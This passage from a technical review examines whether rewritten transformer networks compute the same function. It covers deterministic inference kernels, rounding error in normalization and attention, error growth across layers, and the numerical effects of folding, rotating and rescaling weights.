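Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with a better attention kernel.

Later versions reduced the slowdown in some settings. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with two attention kernels, against 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's best version, although the workloads were different. LMSYS still recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch through the slow kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper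 proposes generating text quickly, checking it periodically with a fixed calculation, and rolling back if the results differ.

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the special kernels by processing each prompt alone, then padding the batch with dummy tokens during generation to keep its size constant. This works because ordinary kernels mostly give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of fixed size. Throughput was 15–324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The guarantee covers only one combination of hardware, software, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model. Their test was short, generating at most eight tokens for each of 32 prompts, but it required log-probabilities as well as tokens to match exactly.

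In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by running the same text repeatedly through each system and checking whether the full list of logits matched bit for bit. They varied the batch, how the system split a long prompt into chunks, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier prompt. They also compared generating a text one token at a time with reading the finished text in a single pass. The table gives the number of matches for vLLM with one attention kernel.

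| Model and mode | Different batches | Different chunks | Generating against reading | Reusing stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |

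The comparison between generating text and reading it back matters most for interpretability, because researchers often study text a model has written by running it back through the model in one pass. With Llama 3.1 8B in the default mode, that pass reproduced the logits from generation at only 53 of 384 positions.

vLLM's batch-invariant mode fixed all of this for Llama but not for Gemma, and SGLang's deterministic mode also had mismatches of every kind on Gemma. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta, and its list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. Qin and colleagues built their own system, with machine-checked proofs that the conditions they varied cannot affect the logits. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than vLLM or SGLang in their default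 modes.

### One checkpoint, two loading routes

Two copies of a model can also produce different outputs when the batch and stored weights are the same. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, converted SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, to BF16 in two ways. Hugging Face's loader converted one copy as it read the file, and Bakshi converted the other after loading it. All 273 weight tensors matched, but on the three-token prompt "Gravity is", only about 35% of the logits were identical, and the largest difference in the last layer's output was 6.0.

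Bakshi didn't find the cause but suspected the matrix operations. The results point instead to the rotary position encoding. In the first layer, the queries, keys and values agreed exactly, and the first difference appeared after attention. The printed logits for the first token also agreed, and one token in three accounts for nearly all of the 35%. The first token can attend only to itself, so a fault in the rotation would not affect it.

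Hugging Face's code keeps the rotation frequencies outside the saved weights. Converting a loaded model to BF16 rounds them, while loading it directly in BF16 leaves them in FP32. Bakshi's comparison covered only the saved weights, so it would have missed this rounding. If this explanation is right, the conversion changed the function itself, and the error grows with the distance between tokens. A 0.2% error in a frequency of 0.7 would throw off the rotation of a key 1,000 tokens away by about 80 degrees. Matching saved weights therefore don't prove that two models are the same, even when neither has been rewritten.

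### Where bitwise identity is useful

Requiring identical bits works well as a software test because nobody has to choose a tolerance. The same kernels on the same machine with the same batch give the same result every time, so a wrapper that only reads internal values should leave every logit unchanged. If one bit differs, the wrapper has altered the calculation. TransformerLens' new wrapper doesn't meet this standard for every model. Its maintainers accept small differences from Hugging Face, even with the original weights and in FP32.

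If a researcher changes one internal value and keeps the batch and the kernels the same, any change in the output comes from that intervention. If they instead run the unmodified prompt alone and the modified ones in a batch of 64, some of the change may come from the difference in batch size.

Bitwise identity is too strict a definition of the same model. Llama 3.1 8B usually produces different bits when it generates a text than when it processes that text as input, so it would not count as the same model in both cases. It would be unfair to rule out a folded copy solely for rounding errors no larger than those differences. Identical bits also don't show that a result is correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism while giving the wrong logits, provided it always gives the same ones. For example, a server that left out a model's softcap every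 time would meet the definition.

Testing on the released weights is still worthwhile because it guards against mistakes in the algebra and the code, which can be far larger than rounding errors. A researcher can do the analysis on folded weights, which TransformerLens recommends for attributing logits to parts of the network, and then repeat the main experiment on the original weights. This requires loading a second copy of the model, since `enable_compatibility_mode` overwrites the weights and the library cannot restore them.

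## The case from error analysis: rounding in normalization, attention and depth

On the error-analysis view, a rewritten network is the same model as the original to within some error, whereas on the first two views it either is the same model or isn't. Whether the error is small enough depends on the purpose. An error of 1% in a head's output may not matter to someone looking for heads that attend to the previous token, but it would hide the effect of an intervention that changes the output by 0.5%.

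The original network has a forward error too. Both runs approximate the same exact function, so

difference between the two runs ≤ forward error of the original + forward error of the rewritten network.

A large difference between the two networks therefore doesn't show which one is further from the exact answer. A researcher has to track the rounding errors through each network to find out.

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. If each sum in the product Wx has d terms, the standard bound that Budzinskiy and colleagues start from is

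|computed Wx − Wx| ≤ γ |W||x|, with γ = du / (1 − du),

where |W| and |x| are W and x without their minus signs. As with any sum, the relative error can still be large if the terms cancel. With a running total in BF16, the bound would be useless from d = 256 onwards, because du would reach 1. With the usual FP32 total and the 1,600 coordinates of GPT-2 XL, γ is about 0.0001. Budzinskiy and colleagues use a separate unit roundoff for the inputs, the running totals, the residual stream and the nonlinear functions, since a real system may keep each in a different format.

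### Normalization and the size of the mean

Suppose the vector x arrives at a normalization layer with a small error. Measured by Euclidean length, the condition numbers have these bounds:

RMSNorm: κ ≤ max|g| · ‖x‖ / ‖g ⊙ x‖

LayerNorm: κ ≤ max|g| · ‖x‖ / ‖g ⊙ (x − mean(x))‖

Unequal gains can raise either one. If a nearly zero coordinate has a gain of 10 and all the others have a gain of 1, an error in that coordinate grows tenfold while the vector as a whole hardly changes.

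If all the gains are equal, they cancel and the bounds become exact. RMSNorm then has a condition number of 1 for every input. LayerNorm's is ‖x‖ / ‖x − mean(x)‖, because subtracting the mean shortens the vector but can leave the error as large as before. The squared length of x is the squared length of the centred vector plus d times the squared mean, so the ratio is also

√(1 + mean(x)² / variance(x)).

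A mean as large as the standard deviation gives a condition number of 1.4, and a mean ten times as large gives about 10.

Take x = (1000.5, 999.5), with mean 1000 and standard deviation 0.5. The condition number is 2,000. Ignoring ε, LayerNorm should return (1, −1). But BF16 numbers just below 1,024 are 4 apart, so both entries round to 1000, and LayerNorm returns (0, 0) after subtracting the mean. RMSNorm returns (1, 1) instead of (1.0005, 0.9995), an error of only 0.05%. Running LayerNorm in FP32 wouldn't help, because the two entries are already equal when they reach it. Storing the stream in FP16 would help, because FP16 numbers are 0.5 apart in this range and both entries fit exactly.

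LayerNorm can also lose accuracy when its input is exact. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that rounding inside an RMSNorm causes only a small relative error in each output coordinate, whatever the input. Their bound for LayerNorm has an extra term that grows with the ratio of the average size of the entries of x to the size of the largest centred entry. In the example this ratio is 1000/0.5, or 2,000 again.

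Baek derives a bound for LayerNorm in which the error grows with

‖x‖ (ε + 2σ²) / (σ² + ε)^(3/2),

where σ² is the variance. When the variance is much larger than ε, this is close to 2‖x‖/σ, so it too is large when the mean dominates. It always falls as ε rises. Raising ε therefore makes a network less sensitive to rounding, but it also changes the function.

### Massive outliers

Massive outliers are the few very large coordinates of the stream that Ashkboos and colleagues spread out by rotation. Budzinskiy and colleagues compare the two normalizations on an artificial vector with one entry of 1 and all the others equal to a small number. Which normalization does better depends on how one measures the errors. The table applies their formulas to a vector of 1,600 coordinates, with the small entries set to 0.025, equal gains and a negligible ε.

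| Input error relative to | Output error relative to | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest entry | The largest entry | 20 | 2 |
| Each entry's own size | Each entry's own size | 2 | 82 |
| The largest entry | Each entry's own size | 60 | 3,280 |

In the first row, the worst error for RMSNorm shifts all 1,599 small entries the same way. Together, these shifts change the length that RMSNorm divides by, which changes the large entry. LayerNorm removes most of the shift when it subtracts the mean.

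In the second row, LayerNorm does worse because the vector's mean is 0.0256, almost the same as the small entries. Centring leaves each of them at about −0.0006, so an error that was small relative to 0.025 is large relative to the centred entry. If the small entries alternate in sign, they are no longer close to the mean, and the condition numbers in this row are 2 for RMSNorm and about 3 for LayerNorm.

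The last row matters to anyone who reads individual coordinates. An error that is tiny relative to the outlier can be large relative to a small coordinate, and both normalizations preserve or worsen this problem. The forward error relative to the length of the whole vector can be small even when this happens, because the outlier accounts for much of that length.

### Centring can make a network more accurate

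The bounds imply that centring the matrices that write to the stream can improve a LayerNorm network, but neither Baek nor Budzinskiy and colleagues test this.

Suppose storing the stream x adds a rounding error of about u‖x‖. After LayerNorm, the relative error is about

u ‖x‖ / ‖x − mean(x)‖.

In the centred network, the stream is y = x − mean(x). Storing it adds an error of about u‖y‖, and the condition number of LayerNorm at y is 1, so LayerNorm's output has a relative error of about u. Centring divides this relative error by √(1 + mean(x)²/variance(x)). In the two-entry example, the centred stream is (0.5, −0.5), which BF16 stores exactly, and LayerNorm returns the correct (1, −1).

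The improvement depends on the stream having a large mean, and a massive outlier alone doesn't produce one. A vector with one entry of 1 and 1,599 zeros has a mean of 1/1,600 and a condition number of 1.0003. Centring helps when most coordinates share an offset. It also adds rounding error when the researcher stores the new weights. If the mean was already near zero, this error may be the only numerical effect.

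Where centring helps, the rewritten network is closer to the exact function than the published one. A researcher who treats the published weights as the reference would then mistake the published network's error for an error in the rewritten one.

### Softmax and large attention scores

Softmax depends on the differences between scores. Rounding errors are relative, so the same format makes larger absolute errors in larger scores, and these can swamp a small difference. If s is the list of probabilities that softmax gives for the scores x, and one measures errors by the largest entry, the condition number is

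κ = 2 · max sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) · max|xᵢ| / max sᵢ.

For two equal scores of 100, the condition number of softmax is 100. Raising one score by the unit roundoff of BF16 (0.39%) and lowering the other by the same proportion gives 100.39 and 99.61, which moves the attention weights from 50/50 to about 69/31. For large enough equal scores, the same relative change moves the weights arbitrarily close to 100/0.

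One actual rounding has a slightly smaller effect at 100, where BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart and a score can move by at most 0.25. Opposite changes of that size to two equal scores shift the weights from 50/50 to 62/38. Rounding can also erase a difference between scores. True scores of 100.24 and 99.76 both round to 100, which turns weights of 62/38 into 50/50.

Keeping the scores in FP32 makes this rounding negligible, but the program may have rounded the queries and keys to 16 bits before taking their dot product. The bounds in both papers therefore include an error in the scores that grows with the sizes of the queries and keys.

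A head is more at risk when the factor sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) is larger. The factor peaks at 0.25, when one token has half the weight. For a head with two scores, the higher of which is 100, the condition number falls from 100 at a tie to 2 when the higher-scoring token has 99% of the weight. Baek's attention bound uses a related measure of softmax's sensitivity, which is also highest when two tokens tie.

Subtracting the highest score first comes closest to quadrupling the sensitivity when many tokens share the weight evenly. The increase disappears as one token takes all of it. The arithmetic inside this shifted softmax also adds a relative error to each probability of at most about

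(n + 2 + 2(max x − min x)) u,

where n is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and scores that span 50, FP32 gives an error below 0.007%.

### Attention sinks and long prompts

For a million tokens, the same formula bounds the error at about 6%, even in FP32. The error in real attention is usually much smaller because the attention weights are concentrated on a few tokens. Many heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens of the prompt, a pattern known as an attention sink.

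A sink limits the rounding error because of the way computers add. Once the running total includes a large exponential, adding one smaller than about u/2 times that size leaves the total exactly where it was. The addition causes no new rounding error. The only loss is the small exponential itself. If k tokens are large enough to count, Budzinskiy and colleagues bound the relative error in each probability of the unshifted softmax by about

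(k + 2)u + the combined probability of all the other tokens.

In one example, only 100 of a million tokens matter, and the multiplier on the unit roundoff u is about 140 instead of a million, including the rounding error from the shift. The error in FP32 is therefore below 0.001%. The proof assumes that the program adds the tokens' terms one at a time and reaches the largest early. An attention sink at the start of the prompt ensures the second condition. GPU kernels that add in blocks would need a separate proof.

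In *LAMPATTENTION*, the same research group (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) tested how few attention scores need high precision. They simulated attention in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with the scores computed in 8-bit arithmetic, then recomputed selected blocks of scores in 16 bits. They selected a block if it might contain the highest score, or if the sum of p(1 − p) over its probabilities p was too large. Recomputing a minority of the blocks restored the models' normal performance, so most scores can carry a large rounding error without much effect on the output.

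Budzinskiy and colleagues bound how far a small change in the input can move the output of the attention block as a whole. The bound grows with the square of the size of the input vectors, which normalization limits. It doesn't grow with the number of tokens if the error is measured as the largest at any single token.

Their bound on the block's own rounding error depends on the sizes of W_Q and W_K separately. In a model without rotary encodings, replacing these matrices with two much larger ones that have the same product therefore raises the bound without changing the function the model computes.

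### How errors travel through the layers

Nearly all of the error bound for the feedforward block comes from the matrix multiplications and the rounding of their inputs. GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2, can magnify an error only slightly because its slope never exceeds 8/7. The block has no weak point comparable to a large mean in normalization or a near-tie in attention. In gated blocks, which multiply two vectors computed from the same input, the bound grows with the square of the input.

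An error made in any block then passes through all the later layers. Let E_k be the error in the stream after layer k. Each layer computes x + f(x), so for small errors

E_k ≈ (I + J_k) E_{k−1} + Δ_k,

where J_k is the matrix of derivatives of f at layer k, and Δ_k is the new error made there. The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, which carries the old error forward unchanged. If ρ_k is the most that J_k can stretch a vector, the layer can multiply the old error by at most 1 + ρ_k. Baek applies this from the first layer to the last and obtains

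relative forward error ≤ u Σ_ℓ (M_ℓ / ‖X_L‖) ∏_{k>ℓ} (1 + ρ_k) + terms of order u².

M_ℓ is the size of the new error in layer ℓ, in units of u, summed over attention, LayerNorm and everything else in the layer. X_L is the exact final output of the L layers. The product is the transport factor, the most that the later layers can magnify an error from layer ℓ. In a network of 12 layers, an error from the first layer can grow by a factor of up to 2.9 if every ρ_k is 0.1, and up to 2,048 if every ρ_k is 1. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) also tracks the error layer by layer, in a Qwen3 model.

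Folding changes M_ℓ but not the transport factor, because each layer still computes the same function of the stream. It can therefore change how much error a network creates without changing how much the later layers magnify that error.

Budzinskiy and colleagues count the attention and feedforward blocks separately, so L layers make 2L blocks. Their bound for a network with RMSNorm and GELU has a similar form:

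absolute forward error ≤ Σ_m Ψ_m ∏_{l>m} Λ_l + terms of order u², with Λ_l ≤ 1 + χ / l^υ.

Here Ψ_m is the new error in block m, and χ depends on the sizes of the weights and gains and on the width of the network. The bound assumes that the length of the stream after m blocks is at least a constant times m^υ. Each block normalizes the stream before reading it, so the same absolute error matters less in a longer vector.

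The exponent makes an enormous difference. In a network with 96 blocks and χ = 1, an error from the first block can grow by a factor of

- 4 × 10²⁸ if the stream doesn't grow (υ = 0);
- about 5 million if it grows with the square root of depth (υ = 0.5);
- about 49 if it grows in proportion to depth (υ = 1).

Square-root growth is typical early in training. Since GPT-2, developers have commonly divided the initial weights of the matrices that write to the stream by the square root of the number of blocks, which limits the magnification in this case.

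### Testing the bounds on GPT-2

Budzinskiy and colleagues tested their bound on GPT-2 XL, which has 96 blocks. They ran the model in FP32 on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens each and treated the FP64 results as exact. They did this with both trained and random weights.

The weights were so large that χ was far above 1 in both the trained and the random model. The products of weight sizes in χ were 30 to 100 times larger in the trained model. Budzinskiy and colleagues call the resulting bound "practically vacuous".

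The bound was more useful as a guide to how the error grows, but only for the random model. In that model, the error grew roughly as the exponential of l^0.24, where l is the number of blocks, while the theory allowed l^0.4. In the trained model, the error grew slowly but exponentially, although the theory predicted polynomial growth. This is probably because the proof assumes weights of the same size in every layer, and training makes the sizes vary.

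A second experiment multiplied the last matrix of every attention and feedforward block by a constant. The theory predicts that the absolute error should grow by the same factor and the relative error should stay the same, unless the stream's pattern of growth changes. The random model behaved as predicted. In the trained model, the pattern changed somewhere between factors of 2 and 5, and the error stopped rising in proportion to the factor. Above 5 it was proportional again. This rescaling is not an equivalent rewriting, because it leaves the embeddings unchanged, but it shows that absolute error can increase simply because the numbers in the network are larger.

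Baek asked whether the layerwise sum can predict which inputs will have the largest errors. The exact terms take a lot of computation, so the score uses estimates from the low-precision run. Baek ran the smallest GPT-2 in BF16 and FP16 on Wikipedia text and compared the final vectors with those from FP32. The 18 runs covered both formats, three text lengths and three random seeds, with 96 passages per run.

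The score's correlation with the measured error was positive in every run and averaged 0.370. Leaving out the transport factor reduced the average to 0.206, and the full score had the higher correlation in 17 of the 18 runs. This is good evidence that later layers affect how much an early error matters. The score is still a weak predictor, since a correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation between passages.

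Baek then tested whether the score identifies the layers that contribute most to the final error. For the eight passages with the largest errors in each run, Baek replaced one low-precision layer at a time with its FP32 version and recorded how much the final error fell. Baek then compared the ranking of layers by this reduction with their ranking by score. The model has 12 layers, so a random guess would pick the top layer one time in 12.

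| Measure of agreement | Baek's score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.362 | 0 |
| Pairs of layers in the right order | 64% | 50% |
| Most important layer identified | 26% | 8% |
| Overlap between the top three | 51% | 25% |
| Overlap between the top five | 62% | 42% |

The score does better than guessing on every measure, but it misses the most important layer about three times in four. A researcher could use it to choose which layers to check first, but not to conclude that the others are safe. The local formulas did much better on their own, with a correlation of 0.999999 between predicted and measured error in a toy attention calculation with two tokens. Most of the difficulty seems to come from combining the layers and estimating the terms in a real network.

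Baek also used the score to decide where to raise ε while training a model in FP32 and running an FP16 copy alongside it. With the same number of changes, the largest error averaged 0.31% when locations were chosen using the score and the share of error due to LayerNorm, and 0.85% when they were chosen at random. The final error hardly differed, at 0.124% and 0.128%. The experiment used only three seeds. Raising ε also changes the function the model computes, so this method can't make a faithful copy of a trained model.

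### Worst-case bounds and typical errors

After 12 layers of arithmetic, those final errors are only about two and a half times the unit roundoff of FP16. Worst-case bounds are much larger, partly because they assume that all the errors have the same sign. If the rounding errors in a sum of 1,600 terms had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the total would be about 40 times a typical single error, since 40 is the square root of 1,600. The bounds also assume that, at every layer, the error points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. *LAMP* (2026) notes that such bounds grow exponentially with depth, so it tries to control the error of each operation instead of the total.

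An error can even matter less after passing through more of the network. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) simulates low-precision arithmetic in a small GPT-2 with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. Random errors at the output matrix raised the model's expected loss fifty times as much as random errors at the last matrix of the feedforward block. The feedforward errors arose further from the output, but little of their random variation reached the predictions. A transport factor can't capture this, because 1 + ρ_k is never below 1.

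Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) report more worrying results in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. They moved the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in very small steps, ran the models in FP32, and divided each change in the final vector by the size of the step. The median ratio was zero in both models because most steps left the final vector unchanged, but the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. They conclude that tiny differences either vanish or grow into large ones in the early layers.

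The huge averages reflect the size of the steps more than the models. A computed function is flat almost everywhere, with occasional jumps, and dividing a jump by a small enough step can give an arbitrarily large slope. The jumps were small. Over a whole series of steps, Llama's final vector moved by at most 0.015 and GPT-OSS's by at most 0.00034. When Islam and colleagues made much larger changes, of size 0.1, the response broadly followed the derivatives of the exact function. At 10⁻¹⁰, the direction of the change hardly mattered. Below some size, a change to the input only reshuffles the rounding errors, so a condition number estimated from such changes gives no information about the exact function.

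Islam and colleagues also cite a proof that the condition number of attention grows exponentially with prompt length. The bound from Budzinskiy and colleagues rules out exponential growth in the absolute error of a single attention block, measured at the worst token. The relative error could still be large if the exact output were close to zero.

A perturbation of the right size can give a practical estimate of typical error. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for finding bugs in distributed training, slightly perturbs the input of a BF16 model and records how far the values in each layer move. The paper reports that these estimates capture the rounding errors of a correct implementation, compares them with the errors bugs cause, and finds similar patterns in GPT and Llama models.

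The method needs no FP64 run, so it suits models too large to run in high precision. It also accounts for the cancellation that worst-case bounds leave out. But it only measures how a network responds to an error at the input, and a rewriting can add errors inside the network. If someone folded a badly scaled gain into a matrix and then rounded the result to BF16, perturbing the input would not measure the error in the rounded weights.

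## Which rewritings amplify rounding error

A rewriting can add rounding error in three ways. First, storing the new weights rounds them. Second, running the rewritten network rounds different intermediate numbers from the original. These two errors are usually a fraction of a percent in BF16 and almost zero in FP32. Third, if the rewriting relies on the inverse of a matrix, the inverse can magnify both errors until no digit of the result is correct.

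The table starts with the mildest rewritings, though the order of the last three depends on the model. Amplification is the largest factor by which a rewriting can magnify a relative error, measured by the length of the vector.

| Rewriting | What it inverts | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a gain into the next matrix | Nothing | None |
| Multiplying query and key matrices together | Nothing | None |
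| Rotating the stream | A rotation | None |
| Rescaling each coordinate | A diagonal matrix | None while the coordinates stay separate, up to the condition number once they mix |
| Whitening (giving every direction the same variance) | The square root of a covariance matrix | Up to √(largest variance / smallest variance) |
| Comparing vectors with an inverse covariance | A covariance matrix | Up to largest variance / smallest variance |
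| Recovering values from keys | The key matrix W_K | Up to κ(W_K) |

### Rounding the folded weights

A BF16 checkpoint is exact as released, because the numbers in the file define the model. Folding multiplies pairs of those numbers, and the products usually have more significant digits than BF16 can store.

If a gain and a weight are both 1.0625, which BF16 stores exactly, their product is 1.12890625, halfway between the neighbouring BF16 numbers 1.125 and 1.1328125. Under the usual rule for ties, the product rounds to 1.125, an error of about 0.35%. The worst possible error is 0.39%.

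The researcher can avoid this error by storing the product in a longer format. The product of two numbers with p significant bits has at most 2p significant bits, so the product of two BF16 numbers needs at most 16, and FP32 has 24.

| Format of the published weights | Format of the folded weights | Largest relative error from storage |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| FP16 | FP16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
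| BF16 or FP16 | FP32 | 0 |
| FP32 | FP32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FP32 | FP64 | 0 |

The zeros apply only to multiplying by the gain, and only if no product is too large or too small for the format. Folded biases and centred weights are sums of many terms, so FP32 still rounds them, by a few parts in a hundred million. If a gain is a power of two, folding it is exact in every format.

The typical error in BF16 is smaller than the worst case. If the rounding errors are independent, a folded matrix gives an output vector that is off by about 0.17% of its length, which is about the same error as rounding the output itself to BF16.

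Folding can also remove a rounding step. Many programs multiply the normalized vector by the gain and round the result to BF16 before applying the next matrix. A folded network skips this step, so the total error may hardly change. But the error that folding removes varies from token to token, while the error in a rounded weight stays the same. Averaging an effect over 10,000 prompts will therefore cancel much of the error that varies by token but may leave all of the weight error.

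Published measurements of this error for folded normalization weights are hard to find. The closest is in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Model merging leads to different output*, about adapters, which are small trained corrections to a model's weights. The model can compute Wx and the correction separately, or a user can merge the correction into W, which is an equivalent rewriting.

The user in the thread merged an FP32 adapter into a 32-layer BF16 model and compared 4,096 outputs for one example. About 10% were identical. The root-mean-square difference was 0.0458 and the largest difference was 0.5. The thread doesn't include the size of the outputs, so the relative error is unknown.

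Merging an adapter in BF16 also loses more precision than folding a gain. If a weight is 1 and its correction is 0.003, the sum rounds back to 1 and the correction is lost. Storing the merged weights in FP32 would avoid most of this loss, although a reply in the thread calls some loss of precision "inevitable".

### Why the condition number matters

When a researcher rewrites Ax as (AT⁻¹)(Tx), the computer stores Tx with an error e, whose length is at most about u‖Tx‖. The next matrix undoes T, which turns the error into T⁻¹e, and

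‖T⁻¹e‖ ≤ ‖T⁻¹‖ · u‖Tx‖ ≤ ‖T⁻¹‖ ‖T‖ · u‖x‖ = κ(T) u‖x‖.

The effect is the same as a relative error of up to κ(T)u in x. Rounding AT⁻¹ for storage can add another error of similar size.

For example, let

T = [[1, 1], [1, 1 + 2⁻⁷]], so that T⁻¹ = [[129, −128], [−128, 128]].

BF16 stores every entry of both matrices exactly. The condition number of T is about 514 because its two rows are almost the same and T⁻¹ recovers x from the small difference between them.

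If x = (0.5, 0.5), then Tx = (1, 1.00390625), and BF16 rounds the second entry to 1. Applying T⁻¹ to (1, 1) gives (1, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5), so a rounding error of 0.39% in one entry produces an error vector as long as x.

FP32 stores this Tx exactly and recovers x. For other vectors, the error bound in FP32 is 514 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves more than four correct digits. The error also depends on the vector. For x = (1, −1), even BF16 stores Tx exactly, and T⁻¹ recovers x.

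A large κ(T) doesn't always mean the rewritten network is worse, because the published network may already use bad coordinates. If someone had published a network in the coordinates of T, changing back would involve a condition number of 514 and make the network more accurate.

### Rotations

A rotation has a condition number of 1, so it doesn't magnify rounding errors as measured by vector length. But the researcher still has to round the new weights to store them, even in FP32, because each one is a sum of thousands of products.

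The rotation Q should be accurate, because the algebra relies on Qᵀ being its inverse, which is true only if Q is exactly a rotation. If a researcher rounds a general Q to BF16 and then folds Q and Qᵀ into different matrices, they no longer quite cancel, and the mismatch can reach a few tenths of a percent. Folding in high precision and rounding only the finished weights avoids this mismatch.

Ashkboos and colleagues do the folding in full precision for QuaRot, their compression method. They use a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ±1/√d. For Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096, so the entries are ±1/64, which all the usual formats store exactly.

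They report that rotated Llama-2 models lost no accuracy when their weights and activations were rounded to the nearest 6-bit or 8-bit value. With 4 bits, the perplexity of Llama-2-70B (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by at most 0.47. These figures combine the effects of rotation and compression. Since the 8-bit models had no measurable loss, the rotation alone probably had no noticeable effect on perplexity, though individual logits could still have changed.

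The idea came from SliceGPT, an earlier method that rotates activations onto their principal components (the directions in which they vary most) and deletes the weakest. Deleting them changes the function the network computes, so SliceGPT's loss of accuracy doesn't measure rounding error.

Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025), in *ProcrustesGPT*, choose a separate rotation for each layer to make the weights easier to compress. This leaves an extra matrix, Q_{ℓ−1}ᵀQ_ℓ, in each skip connection. The rotated network has to multiply the stream by this matrix before the addition, a step the original network doesn't have, and each multiplication adds a new rounding error. Because the matrix is a rotation, it doesn't magnify the errors already there.

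A rounded copy of the extra matrix isn't quite a rotation either. Grishina and colleagues mention a way to store it that happens to fix this. They write it as

Q = (I + K)(I − K)⁻¹, where Kᵀ = −K,

and keep only half of K, to save space. Any K of this form gives a rotation, so rounding its entries gives a slightly different rotation and nothing worse. The formula can't represent a matrix that exactly reverses some direction, and close to such a matrix the entries of K become very large. The perplexities in the paper are for compressed models, so they don't isolate the error from rotating.

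### What a rotation does to small coordinates

A rotation can destroy the accuracy of small coordinates while keeping the vector as a whole accurate. Take the stream vector (1000, 1), which BF16 stores exactly. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (707.8, 706.4). BF16 numbers are 4 apart in this range, so both entries round to 708. Rotating back gives (1001.3, 0).

The error is only 0.16% of the vector's length, but it erases the small coordinate. This matters if the next layer gives very little weight to the large coordinate. With weights of 0.001 and 1, the correct output is 2, but the rotated network gives about 1.

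QuaRot addresses a different situation. A 4-bit integer format usually makes a whole group of numbers share one scale, so a single outlier forces coarse rounding on all of them, and spreading it out helps. In BF16, each number has its own exponent, so an outlier doesn't affect the rounding of its neighbours. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 43 methods that change coordinates before compressing, notes that on an ideal floating-point grid, a rotation can increase the error by breaking up a favourable pattern in which large activations are multiplied by small weights.

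Among the newer methods the survey covers, SpinQuant learns its rotation, while FlatQuant learns maps that needn't be rotations, so their condition numbers can exceed 1. According to Jokar, a rotation of the stream or a diagonal scaling can be merged into the stored weights. Many of the other maps must run as an extra step for every token, which adds rounding.

### Rescaling coordinates

A diagonal scaling amplifies rounding error far less than you would expect from its condition number, because each coordinate keeps its own relative accuracy. Scaling a coordinate and later undoing it adds only a few rounding errors, or none if the factors are powers of two. The error can be larger if a number overflows or underflows, which is most likely in FP16.

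Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, combine scaling with rotation. They study how someone could disguise a model copied from another, and their disguise rotates the stream and replaces every gain g with an arbitrary new gain g′. With R as the rotation and row vectors, a matrix that reads the normalized stream becomes

W → diag(1/g′) Rᵀ diag(g) W.

The rotated network multiplies by g′ just before applying this matrix, so g′ and 1/g′ cancel coordinate by coordinate. If the new gains ranged from 0.001 to 1,000, their condition number would be a million, but they would still cause only ordinary rounding errors.

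Zhu and colleagues applied the disguise to Llama-2-7B and two fine-tuned versions of it. They report a score labelled JSD, presumably the logarithm of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The score between the original Llama-2-7B and one fine-tuned version was −10.874 both before and after the disguise, and the score for the other version was −12.101 both times. A summary score like this can stay the same even if predictions for individual tokens change, but it is one of the few output comparisons for a rewriting of this kind.

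Their proof that the outputs stay the same leaves out Llama's rotary position encodings. The omission doesn't affect the rotation of the stream or the new gains. But the disguise also rotates queries and keys, and that rotation would have to be compatible with the encodings.

Dividing by a tiny gain can greatly amplify rounding error after an operation has mixed the coordinates. Suppose a LayerNorm has gains of 1 and 0.001, and both weights that follow are 1. Folding the gains into the weights gives 1 and 0.001, and centring changes these to 0.4995 and −0.4995. BF16 then rounds them to 0.5 and −0.5.

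The folded network still works, giving 1 instead of 0.999 for the normalized vector (1, −1). But a researcher who kept the exact mean, 0.5005, couldn't accurately recover the second original weight. Adding the mean back gives 0.0005, and dividing by the gain, 0.001, gives 0.5 instead of the correct 1. Centring mixed the small weight with a large one, so its rounding error was in proportion to the large one, and the division made that error a thousand times larger. In FP32, the same steps would be wrong by a few thousandths of a percent.

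### Multiplying and factoring attention matrices

Multiplying W_Q by W_Kᵀ involves no inverse. The original network rounds each query and key before taking their dot product. The multiplied form never computes queries or keys, so it avoids those roundings, but storing the product matrix requires rounding it.

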